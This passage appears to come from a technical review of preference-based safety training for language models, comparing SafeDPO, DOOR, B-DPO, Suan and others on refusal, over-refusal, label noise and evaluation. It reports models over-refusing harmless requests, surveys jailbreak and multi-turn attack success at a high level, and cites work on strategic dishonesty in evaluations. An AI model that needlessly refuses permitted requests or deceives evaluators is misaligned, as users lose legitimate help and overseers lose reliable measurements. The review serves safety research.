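The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and sampled two responses from each to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They marked refusals as better than other responses and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

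On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar. The training included no helpfulness data that would have pushed the models away from refusing. A developer can't tell from a log of the recorded pairs which new responses are becoming more likely, because those responses aren't in the data. The developer has to sample fresh responses to held-out harmful prompts at several checkpoints and count the unsafe ones.

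To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the winner and the loser, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, training on subsets with higher scores always lowered the winners' likelihood more. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

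The raw score also tends to be high when the losing response is longer. In safety data, a short refusal is often preferred to a long harmful answer, so Razin and colleagues adjusted for length before filtering. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also raised it, but with more than that the rate fell again. Adding a loss term that directly trains the model to reproduce the preferred response also prevented the fall, without discarding data, but raised refusals less.

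SafeDPO removes one source of the problem by dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe. But it keeps pairs in which both are safe, and both of those may be refusals. In the third round of Safe RLHF, both responses were safe in 83% of pairs. A developer who applied SafeDPO to an already cautious model, using that model's own responses, could therefore have the same problem.

### Why DPO is a poor fit for learning to refuse

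Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace two weaknesses to the DPO gradient. They treat each response as a single token, with a score s, called a logit, that the model converts into a probability. An update then moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−u) · (∇s_safe − ∇s_harmful)

The weight σ(−u) is the same for both responses and shrinks as the gap grows. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 10% each to a refusal and a recorded harmful answer, and the other 80% to answers outside the data. If training cuts the harmful answer to 0.01% and leaves the refusal at 10%, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.03 at β = 0.5, so training has almost stopped even though the refusal is no more likely than before.

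The other weakness is that the formula has no term for the remaining 80%. If an unrecorded harmful answer resembles the refusal in the model's internal representation, an update can make both more likely. SafeDPO's margin makes the weight fade later, but the weight still applies equally to the two recorded responses, so the margin doesn't ensure that the safe response becomes more likely.

Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the pairwise comparison with two separate objectives, in a method called dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR):

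L_DOOR = −E[ log π_θ(y_safe | x, start of y_harm) + (2/β) log σ(−β log(π_θ(y_harm|x)/π_ref(y_harm|x))) ]

The first term trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. It raises the refusal's logit with a strength that does not depend on the harmful answer's probability, and it lowers the logits of other likely responses. The second term is an unlearning loss, which makes the recorded harmful answer less likely than under the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". It identifies them by comparing token probabilities under a safety-trained model and the reference model.

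The experiments used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with safety prompts from SORRY-Bench and another set of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

| Training | Partly harmful answer | Optimised text (GCG) | Several turns | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
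| Refusal training only | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 |

Refusal training accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO when part of a harmful answer is already present. This test resembles the training examples with harmful openings, so it favours methods that use them. Adding the unlearning term to refusal training helped more against GCG, cutting the attack success rate from 14.3% to 9.3%. None of the methods did much to stop attacks spread over several turns. On Gemma, these attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against DPO, 52.5% against DOOR and 34.7% against W-DOOR.

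A useful warning sign is that training has changed mainly the first few tokens of the model's responses. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern with DPO when they measured the KL divergence from the base model at each token position. Training on refusals that follow harmful openings also changed later tokens. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the correct refusal an even lower probability than the original model did. Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests because nearly all its answers start with a refusal.

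DOOR's main safety objective is refusal, whereas the hard constraint allows any safe answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that DOOR's objective can teach the model to refuse some requests needlessly.

### The model learns one response better than the other

A large reward gap may also mean that the model has memorised one response. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* checks for this by estimating the mutual information between the prompt and the response. The estimate is the model's average uncertainty about each response token without the prompt, minus the same average with the prompt. A high value suggests that the model strongly associates the response with the prompt.

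The paper computed this value for 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, half of them responses to harmful prompts. On those prompts, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct tended to have higher values for the safe response. On harmless prompts, the values tended to be higher for the response annotators liked less.

Next, the paper split the pairs at the median difference and ran DPO on each half. Training on the pairs with larger differences produced a larger reward gap but a less safe model. For Mistral, that model was less safe by 1.28 points on StrongREJECT and 4 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest, another safety test. These drops in safety are small, but they show that a growing reward gap is not evidence of improving safety.

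The proposed remedy, Balanced DPO (B-DPO), multiplies the two implicit rewards in the loss by different weights:

a_w = 2I_l^1.5 / (I_w^1.5 + I_l^1.5) and a_l = 2I_w^1.5 / (I_w^1.5 + I_l^1.5)

I_w and I_l are the mutual information values for the winner and the loser. If I_w is 2 and I_l is 1, the winner's weight is 0.52 and the loser's is 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall size of the update close to DPO's. Computing the weights added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour training run.

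B-DPO raised the StrongREJECT safety score from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% on Qwen, from 70.3% to 73.5% on Mistral, and from 78.9% to 85.6% on Vicuna-7B. The reason for the gain is less clear. On Qwen, the new weights alone reached only 85.3%, while the correction factor alone reached 86.6% even though it had no new weights to correct for. Repeated runs would help show how much of the gain comes from balancing the responses.

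B-DPO also conflicts with the dual-objective critique by Zhao and colleagues, who recommend training harder on refusals. On harmful prompts, the safe response usually has the higher mutual information, so B-DPO weakens the push towards it and strengthens the push against the harmful response. Both methods beat DPO in their own tests, so neither diagnosis of DPO's problems is likely to be complete.

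SafeDPO's weak result against GCG, mentioned earlier, was on Mistral, and training had made the model more vulnerable to that attack. Mistral's safety score against GCG was 77.0% before training. DPO also lowered it, to 65.3%, while B-DPO raised it to 81.8%. SafeDPO and DPO both improved Mistral's StrongREJECT score, although they lowered its GCG score.

### The faults that Suan tries to correct

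*Suan* makes three objections to direct preference losses. DPO does not account for how likely a pair was initially. Its penalty for moving away from the reference model applies only to recorded responses, so it is a poor substitute for the true KL penalty. Some of the theory also assumes that the reference model generated those responses, which is rarely true.

The proposed loss is

L = −log σ(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + τ) + β Σ log cosh(½ log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

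where the sum covers both responses. The first term compares the policy's actual probabilities, so it has little effect when the safe response is already much more likely. The second term penalises each response for moving away from its reference probability in either direction, which counteracts likelihood displacement. The paper uses τ = 1 and β = 0.1.

In the serial-killer example, the reference model already makes the refusal the more likely response, and the pair starts with a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 under DPO and almost 1 under SafeDPO with Δ = 10. Although *Suan* calls τ a preference margin, raising τ makes training on a pair end sooner, the opposite of raising SafeDPO's Δ, which prolongs it.

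This protection weakens the safety objective. If the reference model strongly favours the harmful response and the two log-probabilities can move freely, training settles once the safe response is only about seven times as likely as the harmful one. Under SafeDPO's loss, that ratio would keep growing.

The paper compares the methods on eight base models, each fine-tuned first on general instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table shows the published scores averaged over the eight models. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects.

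| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval (1–5) | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.6% | 4.3 | 59.0% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.3 | 58.3% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 3.9 | 54.6% |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 3.2 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.4 | 57.7% |

Across four safety benchmarks and eight models, SafeDPO had a lower attack success rate than Suan in all 32 comparisons, and DPO did in 31. These results do not support the abstract's claim that Suan has superior safety. The paper discounts some of these cases because the text had deteriorated badly, and a model that writes nonsense is unlikely to give useful harmful instructions. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Suan gives up some safety but keeps much more of the model's usefulness.

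Even that comparison favours Suan, because its τ and β were chosen using three of the benchmarks in the paper's main results, while the other methods were run with their published defaults. The experiments still show why text quality should be checked alongside safety scores. With β = 0.01, DPO's output on Llama-3.1 was so poor that its attack success rate meant little. SafeDPO's Gemma-2 model scored 9.86 out of 10 for the variety of its answers but only 1.12 out of 5 for their usefulness, which suggests degenerate text.

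### Wrong safety labels

Wrong safety labels are especially harmful in SafeDPO because it edits its training pairs according to them. Each pair has two labels, so a pair is more likely to contain a mistake than a single label is to be wrong. If the 81.7% agreement on BeaverTails safety labels is between two workers who make mistakes independently, each worker is wrong about 10% of the time.

Suppose that the true mix of pairs matches the first round of Safe RLHF, with 41% safe–safe, 15% mixed and 44% unsafe–unsafe. With a 10% error rate for each label, SafeDPO would treat about 28% of the pairs as mixed. Their true composition would be:

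| True pair | Share of apparent mixed pairs | What SafeDPO learns |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, labels correct | 45% | To prefer the safe answer |
| Both safe | 26% | To avoid an acceptable answer |
| Both unsafe | 28% | To prefer one harmful answer to another |
| Mixed, labels reversed | Under 1% | To prefer the harmful answer |

More than half of the confident safety signals would therefore be wrong. This estimate is a rough warning rather than a forecast, because real mistakes probably cluster among borderline responses, where choosing the wrong winner does less damage. Taking the majority of three independent labels would cut the error rate to 2.8% and raise the share of correctly labelled mixed pairs to 76%.

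Mislabelled pairs may show up in the logs as mixed pairs whose gap u stays low while similar pairs improve. These pairs are worth rereading early, before the model memorises them. A developer could also directly estimate how clean the labels need to be by flipping a known share of them, retraining and measuring how much worse the model performs.

Plain DPO also suffers from wrong preferences, and one of the losses that Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, include in their study corrects for them:

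L = −E[ (1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the chance that a recorded preference is reversed. On average, the correction cancels the effect of the reversals. But for a single pair, the gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 when ε is 0.1, so the loss keeps increasing the margin even on a pair the model has already learned. The correction relies on correct and reversed examples of similar pairs offsetting each other. It also doesn't fit SafeDPO's main label problem, since most of the errors in the example mislabel another kind of pair as mixed instead of reversing a preference.

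### Loss of general ability

Alami and colleagues raised the safety score of Falcon 11B from 57.64% to 99.90%, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Average toxicity scores under adversarial prompts fell from over 0.6 to less than 0.07. But general ability declined, most noticeably in mathematics. Safety training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the safety pairs don't train it to preserve skills that they don't exercise.

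They recommend noise contrastive alignment (NCA) as the best balance between safety and general performance among the losses they tried. NCA gives the preferred response its own target instead of relying only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. That part of the loss is lowest when the preferred response's implicit reward is log 2 (about 0.69), so the loss rises if the response's probability falls below its reference value. This may be why NCA preserves more of the model's ability, although the results don't isolate this effect.

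How much ability a model loses depends heavily on the model and the training set-up. In *Suan*'s experiments, SafeDPO reduced Gemma-2's MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 33.2%, but Qwen-3's only fell from 69.9% to 69.2%. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Qwen-2's score in school mathematics barely changed, going from 71.2% before SafeDPO training to 71.5% after it.

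Differences in training may explain much of this disagreement. *Suan* used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the B-DPO experiments used 3 to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The small added weights that *Suan* trained usually tolerate a higher rate, but a rate at least 40 times higher is still a large difference. In addition, half of the B-DPO training prompts were harmless, which gave the model more practice at ordinary tasks. SafeDPO's objective therefore doesn't inevitably cause a severe loss of ability.

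Zhao and colleagues included ordinary instruction data in training for every method they tested and gave it 80% of the weight in the loss. DPO still reduced Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy from 53.6% to 47.8%, while DOOR reduced it to 50.4%. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first of ten epochs, and longer training reduced general ability more with DPO than with the refusal-based methods. Testing general ability at each checkpoint can show when to stop training.

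### Harmful behaviour is suppressed, not removed

A model can pass every safety test and still retain what it needs to produce harmful text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), an early study of GPT-2, identified vectors in the network's weights that promote toxic words when active. DPO made the model less toxic but left these vectors in place. After training, every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. Many tiny changes together steered the model away from toxic output.

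The earlier explanation was that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which studied Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Medium, argues that this is incomplete because it assumes that toxicity is confined to a small part of the network. The paper doesn't show that DPO erases toxicity rather than suppressing it.

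Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety training. After DPO, Gemma-2-2B's internal representations of safe and harmful responses remained close to those of the original model, while W-DOOR separated them more clearly. Clearer separation is not proof of removal either, and more than a third of multi-turn attacks still succeeded against W-DOOR.

A model could in principle satisfy the hard constraint while keeping all the knowledge needed to write unsafe responses. Developers can't tell from ordinary training logs how much of that knowledge remains, but they can look for it by trying unfamiliar attacks, examining the model's internal states, or checking how little further fine-tuning it takes to bring the harmful behaviour back. If the model's weights are public, the last test is the most important, because anyone can fine-tune the model.

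## Testing the trained model

A developer needs at least five measurements to judge a safety-trained model, because a model unfit for release can score well on any one of them.

| Measurement | What it shows | A bad model that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ratio on dangerous prompts | How often answers are safe | One that refuses everything |
| Distribution of cost | How severe the harm is, including in the worst answers | One whose harmful answers fool the cost model |
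| Helpfulness on harmless requests | Whether answers are still useful | One that also helps with crimes |
| Over-refusal | How often the model refuses harmless requests, wholly or partly | One that never refuses |
| General ability | Whether knowledge and reasoning survived training | One that knows the answers but won't give them |

The harmless ratio and the average cost can rank two models in opposite orders. On the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, Kim and colleagues found that Safe RLHF gave a safe response 89.0% of the time and P-SACPO 85.5%. But P-SACPO had the better harmlessness score (the negative of the average cost), at 4.16 against 3.63. Either its safe answers were further below the cost threshold or its unsafe ones were milder. The two summary figures can't show which, but a histogram of the costs or the average cost of the worst 5% of responses would.

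General-ability tests can miss over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a study separate from SafeDPO, fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that differed only in how the refusals were written. The three models averaged between 53.3% and 54.1% on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding prompts they answered properly ranged from 39% to 71%.

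### XSTest and the price of a perfect score

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of over-refusal, contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke". Others place a violent act in a video game or direct it at weeds in a garden. The test also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The researchers created these by changing as few words as possible, for example turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person.

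Over-refusal includes partial refusals, in which the model objects to a question but answers it anyway. When asked about killing time at an airport, one model said it couldn't support harmful activities, then suggested ways to pass the time. In the original study, Llama-2-70B's chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral-7B-Instruct refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones.

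Kim and colleagues ran XSTest on seven models, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Training | Over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts | Harmless ratio on 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers, compared with 31 for Safe RLHF and 28 for SACPO. But it refused 31 harmless questions, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF and 6 for SACPO. This difference in over-refusal is too large to attribute to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 9% to 17% for SafeDPO and 2% to 6% for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF and SACPO differ by only two or three prompts on each measure, which is too few to be meaningful.

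What these percentages mean for everyday use depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 100 are dangerous and 500 are harmless but sound like XSTest questions. At the rates in the table, SafeDPO would give about 16 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF and refuse 46 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the unsafe answers are and what the refused users needed. Röttger and colleagues point out that people do ask how to "blow up a balloon", but seldom ask for a fictional character's social security number. A breakdown of SafeDPO's 31 refusals by question type would therefore be more useful than the total.

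The rates also depend on how the judge treats partial refusals. When Röttger and colleagues compared three ways of counting refusals on Llama 2, human annotators counted 59.6% of the responses as full or partial refusals, GPT-4 counted 36%, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" counted 48.4%. All three methods ranked the models in the same order. GPT-5.1 may be more accurate than GPT-4, but if it also misses partial refusals, the over-refusal rates in the table are too low. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite problem. Its first judge, based on GPT-4.1-mini, classed partial refusals as refusals when they needed to be counted as answers for the study. Developers should decide how to count partial refusals, then read a sample of responses to check that the judge follows that rule.

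### Whether the hard constraint causes the caution

Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's over-refusal to its hard constraint. They argue that because the optimal policy never gives unsafe responses, the trained model may become cautious about harmless prompts worded like unsafe ones. Methods that limit the average cost still allow some risky answers, which may make the trained models less cautious.

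The optimal policy doesn't over-refuse. On a harmless prompt where every likely answer is safe, the hard constraint removes none of those answers, so the optimal policy is almost the same as it would be without the constraint. It would explain how to kill an opponent in Call of Duty, for example. Over-refusal must therefore come from training, where the model learns to react to words that harmless and dangerous prompts share. Training towards the hard constraint may make this error more likely, but other parts of the training method could do the same.

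One possible cause of the over-refusal is the safety margin, Δ = 10, which keeps training on mixed pairs long after plain DPO would have almost stopped. *BSO* reports that its model avoided risky answers too much when the equivalent penalty reached 40 or more, though the evidence is falling scores, not a test of over-refusal. Training SafeDPO with Δ = 0 would isolate the margin's effect, because Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the optimal policy, so the hard constraint would stay the same. If over-refusal fell to 3% or 4%, the margin would be the cause. Their XSTest results include only one SafeDPO model, so they can't separate the effect of the margin from that of the hard constraint.

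The wording of the safe responses may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim split typical safety responses into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, with or without the stock refusal. Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless XSTest questions answered from 39% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 75% for Mistral-7B. Llama's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanation named the specific act, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal", Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions.

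These models were trained on example answers, not with DPO, so the effect may be smaller for SafeDPO. Even so, a change in wording changed over-refusal by far more than the 9-point gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because DPO-HARMLESS was trained on the same dataset and refused only 4% of the harmless questions. But wording and a large margin could reinforce each other, because if many safe responses begin with the same apology, a large margin would train the model towards that apology for longer.

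*Suan* provides evidence that models can over-refuse without a hard constraint. Across eight model families, both plain DPO and SafeDPO led to high refusal rates on the harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but aren't. IPO, which aims for a finite gap between the preferred and rejected responses, led to few such refusals but improved safety only slightly. The high learning rate in those experiments may have exaggerated the problem for DPO and SafeDPO.

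SafeDPO may also be further along the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal as the other methods. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training that makes a model refuse more toxic prompts generally also makes it refuse more harmless ones that look similar. The table gives one point for each method, so it can't show how much SACPO would over-refuse if a larger multiplier brought its harmless ratio close to 100%. Comparing the methods at equal safety would test this. For now, the margin and the wording of the data are at least as plausible explanations as the hard constraint.

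### What 200 prompts without a failure can prove

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

For 200 prompts, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is 1.5%. SafeDPO's perfect score on XSTest is therefore compatible with about one unsafe answer in every 67 prompts of the same kind.

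| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 798 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a failure rate of 1.5%, a model would give 15,000 unsafe answers to a million dangerous requests. Users can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1.5% chance of getting an unsafe answer, the chance of getting at least one is 14% after ten attempts and 78% after 100.

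The bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test prompts are typical of those the model will receive, but the unsafe XSTest prompts are small edits of handwritten questions. Röttger and colleagues intended them as a check on the harmless prompts and say that they are not a comprehensive safety test. They also found that small changes to a prompt could make a model comply instead of refusing, so a developer should test several wordings of each request.

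The formula also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and such mistakes can matter more than the sample size. On 798 PKU-SafeRLHF-30K prompts, GPT-4 found no unsafe SafeDPO responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.37% on the unsafe rate. The Safe RLHF project's cost model rated 25 responses to the same prompts unsafe, or 3.1%. Some of these may be false alarms, but the human annotators in Kim and colleagues' smaller study also found some unsafe responses.

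If a judge detects only a fraction d of unsafe answers, the bound has to be divided by d. For a judge that catches half of them, the bound for 200 clean results rises from 1.5% to 3%. To estimate what a judge misses, people can relabel a random sample of the responses it called safe. If they find no unsafe answers among 300 of these, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the responses the judge called safe were unsafe.

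### When a judge counts safety as helpfulness

A language model asked to score helpfulness may give a harmful answer a low score because it is harmful. Kim and colleagues scored the same methods with a reward model, on the scale where SFT is 0 and DPO on helpfulness is 10, and with GPT-4. (The reward-model scores differ slightly from those in their ablations.)

| Training | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Harmlessness, GPT-4 |
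|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 4.25 | 5.61 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10 | 4.32 | 4.71 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 9.08 | 5.43 | 6.17 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 0.52 | 6.69 | 8.42 |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 7.68 | 9.57 |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 8.14 | 9.92 |

GPT-4's helpfulness scores follow its harmlessness scores almost exactly. The model trained only for helpfulness comes second to last, while DPO-HARMLESS, which the reward model rated barely more helpful than SFT, scores much higher. The instructions for judging helpfulness listed qualities such as accuracy, clarity, completeness and politeness, and didn't mention harm. Even so, GPT-4 gave a detailed list of scams 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and gave 8 to a reply that suggested finding a side job.

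The instructions for judging harmlessness also mix helpfulness with safety. They tell the judge to reward responses that follow the user's instructions, and to expect more helpful information from responses that are already safe. *BSO* used the same helpfulness instructions with DeepSeek-V4, so part of the helpfulness advantage it reports may also come from safety.

Rankings can change with the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method with the SFT model using three sets of instructions: their own, those from the Safe RLHF paper, and those from Huang and colleagues. The table shows how often each method won on helpfulness.

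| Training | SafeDPO instructions | Safe RLHF instructions | Huang and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 37.8% | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 55.7% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 65.1% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 77.7% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| SafeDPO | 84.1% | 91.6% | 91.6% |

SafeDPO came first and DPO on helpfulness last in every column, but the order of the others varied. DPO-SAFEBETTER beat DPO-HARMLESS only under the Safe RLHF instructions. Safe RLHF's lead over DPO-SAFEBETTER was 22 points under the SafeDPO instructions but only 3 under those of Huang and colleagues. Under the latter, DPO-SAFEBETTER arguably did better than Safe RLHF, because it lost to SFT 7.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for Safe RLHF.

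Scores for individual answers varied even more. When a user wanted to punch a colleague, Safe RLHF's advice to talk to him instead scored 10 for helpfulness under the SafeDPO instructions and 1 under those of Huang and colleagues. The instructions differed in format as well as wording. The SafeDPO instructions are for scoring one answer at a time, and the other two sets are for comparing a pair.

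To reduce the influence of safety, Kim and colleagues also compared helpfulness only where GPT-5.1 judged both answers safe. SafeDPO's win rate on helpfulness fell from 84.5% to 62.1% against DPO, and from 65.9% to 59.7% against Safe RLHF. Safety therefore explained much of its advantage over DPO, but less of that over Safe RLHF. This filter keeps only the prompts on which the less safe model gave a safe answer, and many of them are still requests for something harmful. Testing helpfulness on a separate set of harmless prompts, as Wachi and colleagues did for SACPO, avoids both problems.

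Human annotators also need a clear definition of helpfulness. The SafeDPO study required its annotators to mark safe redirections as unhelpful, while the PKU-SafeRLHF labels often class them as both safe and helpful. One such redirection is advice on managing frustration, given to a user who wants to abuse a pet. A helpfulness score is hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes the instructions used to produce it.

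### Harms, attacks and conversations

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 harmlessness instructions that list the same 14 kinds of harm as BeaverTails, with no separate entry for malware or other cyberattacks. Because the training labels and the test use the same list, any kind of harm missing from the labels is also missing from the test. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses a broader test, with 44 categories of harmful prompt and 20 jailbreak attacks (ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards), and checks general ability with MMLU. It does not include SafeDPO in its comparison.

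High scores on familiar prompts may not carry over to attacks. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* warns that existing methods make models safer on prompts like their training data but generalise poorly to unfamiliar ones. For *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human annotators labelled two models' responses to the same jailbreak prompts, and the model trained with Safe RLHF, a constrained RLHF method, sometimes gave harmful information. The prompts came from the team behind the competing model, so the results show that Safe RLHF can fail but not how often it would fail against other attackers.

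Conversations with several turns are a clearer gap. Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on single questions, and XSTest also uses these. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, attacks spread over several turns succeeded about half the time against a Llama model trained with plain DPO. A user can split a dangerous request into steps that each look harmless, so a label on one response may not reflect the harm in the whole exchange. SafeDPO's margin offers no obvious protection against this.

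### Languages and images

XSTest is entirely in English, and OR-Bench's refusal detector recognises only English phrases. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) extends the detector to French and German, using lists of phrases that models produce in those languages instead of translations. The paper describes over-refusal in mid-resource European languages as underexplored. It also reports that telling a model it was working for a legal authority could make it refuse more, so developers should run refusal tests with the instructions the model will have when deployed. The published SafeDPO results don't show whether its safety or its over-refusal carries over to other languages.

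*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests plain DPO on prompts that include images. Its dataset, MMSafe-PO, has 5,667 prompts that combine text and an image, converted from text conversations in Anthropic's preference data. Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, and about half include earlier turns of a conversation. Training LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, on this dataset with DPO raised its share of safe responses from 61% to 82%. The paper's own method raised it to 89% by adding a second rejected response that the model writes without seeing the image, which trains the model to pay more attention to what the image shows. Neither method includes a safety constraint.

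Li and colleagues also found a visual form of over-refusal. They took ten dangerous prompts that the model had handled correctly and replaced each image with a harmless one. The success rate fell by 50%, because the model often treated the request as dangerous from its text alone. For example, it correctly refused to help a user carry drugs across the Mexican border, but then failed to help when the same question was about a suitcase. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but the design is worth copying on a larger scale because it changes only the image.

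### Tool-using agents and larger models

The main experiments for SafeDPO, *BSO* and *Suan* score written answers from models without tools. An agent that can send emails or run code may cause harm through an action while its text looks harmless, or through a series of actions that are each acceptable. Applying the hard constraint to agents would require safety labels for whole sequences of actions, and the test would have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. High harmless ratios on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K are therefore not evidence that SafeDPO makes an agent safe.

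The models in these experiments are also small. Kim and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, *Suan* up to 12 billion and *BSO* up to 3 billion. A larger model may better distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar, but size alone doesn't guarantee this. In the original XSTest study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused far more harmless questions than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The two had different safety training, so only testing SafeDPO on larger models can show how its over-refusal changes with size.

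## Direct methods against constrained RLHF

In human ratings, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF were about equally safe and equally helpful, and SafeDPO took a twenty-fifth of the training time. Yet Beaver-v3, the model from Safe RLHF's third round, outperformed PD-DPO in a test by PD-DPO's own developers. These results are compatible because the SafeDPO experiment compared training methods on one fixed dataset, while the PD-DPO experiment compared training on a fixed dataset against three rounds of training with new human labels.

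### What each method needs

The table lists what a developer must supply beyond the policy, the reference model and β.

| Method | Constraint | Auxiliary models | Fresh samples | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Expected cost | Reward model, cost model, two critics | Throughout training | Cost limit, starting λ, λ step size, PPO and scoring-model settings |
| SafeDPO | Hard | None | None | Δ |
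| BSO | Hard, approximated by a finite penalty | None | None | K and the weighting exponent λ |
| BFPO | Preference for safety, no limit | None | None | α |
| C-DPO | Expected cost | Reward and cost models | To update λ | Cost limit, starting λ, λ step size |
| MoCAN | Average safety gain of at least b | Reward and safety models | Once, from the reference model | b |
| PeCAN | Average safety gain of at least b | Two DPO-trained models | Once, from the reference model | b |
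| MODPO | None, only a fixed weight | Cost model or reward model | None | w |
| SACPO | Expected cost | Helpful model | None | β/λ |
| P-SACPO | Expected cost, without a guarantee | Helpful model and cautious model | None | λ_max and q |
| PD-DPO | Expected cost | Helpful model | To update λ, unless it is fixed | Cost limit, starting λ, its upper bound and step size |

Du and colleagues argue that PD-DPO saves memory because it trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF, C-DPO, MoCAN and PeCAN each train three. PD-DPO does need less memory than Safe RLHF, which holds all six of its networks in memory at once during PPO. The saving over the other direct methods is smaller than one would expect from the model counts, because those methods train their models one after another and can score the dataset before policy training begins. At any moment, they need about as much memory as plain DPO.

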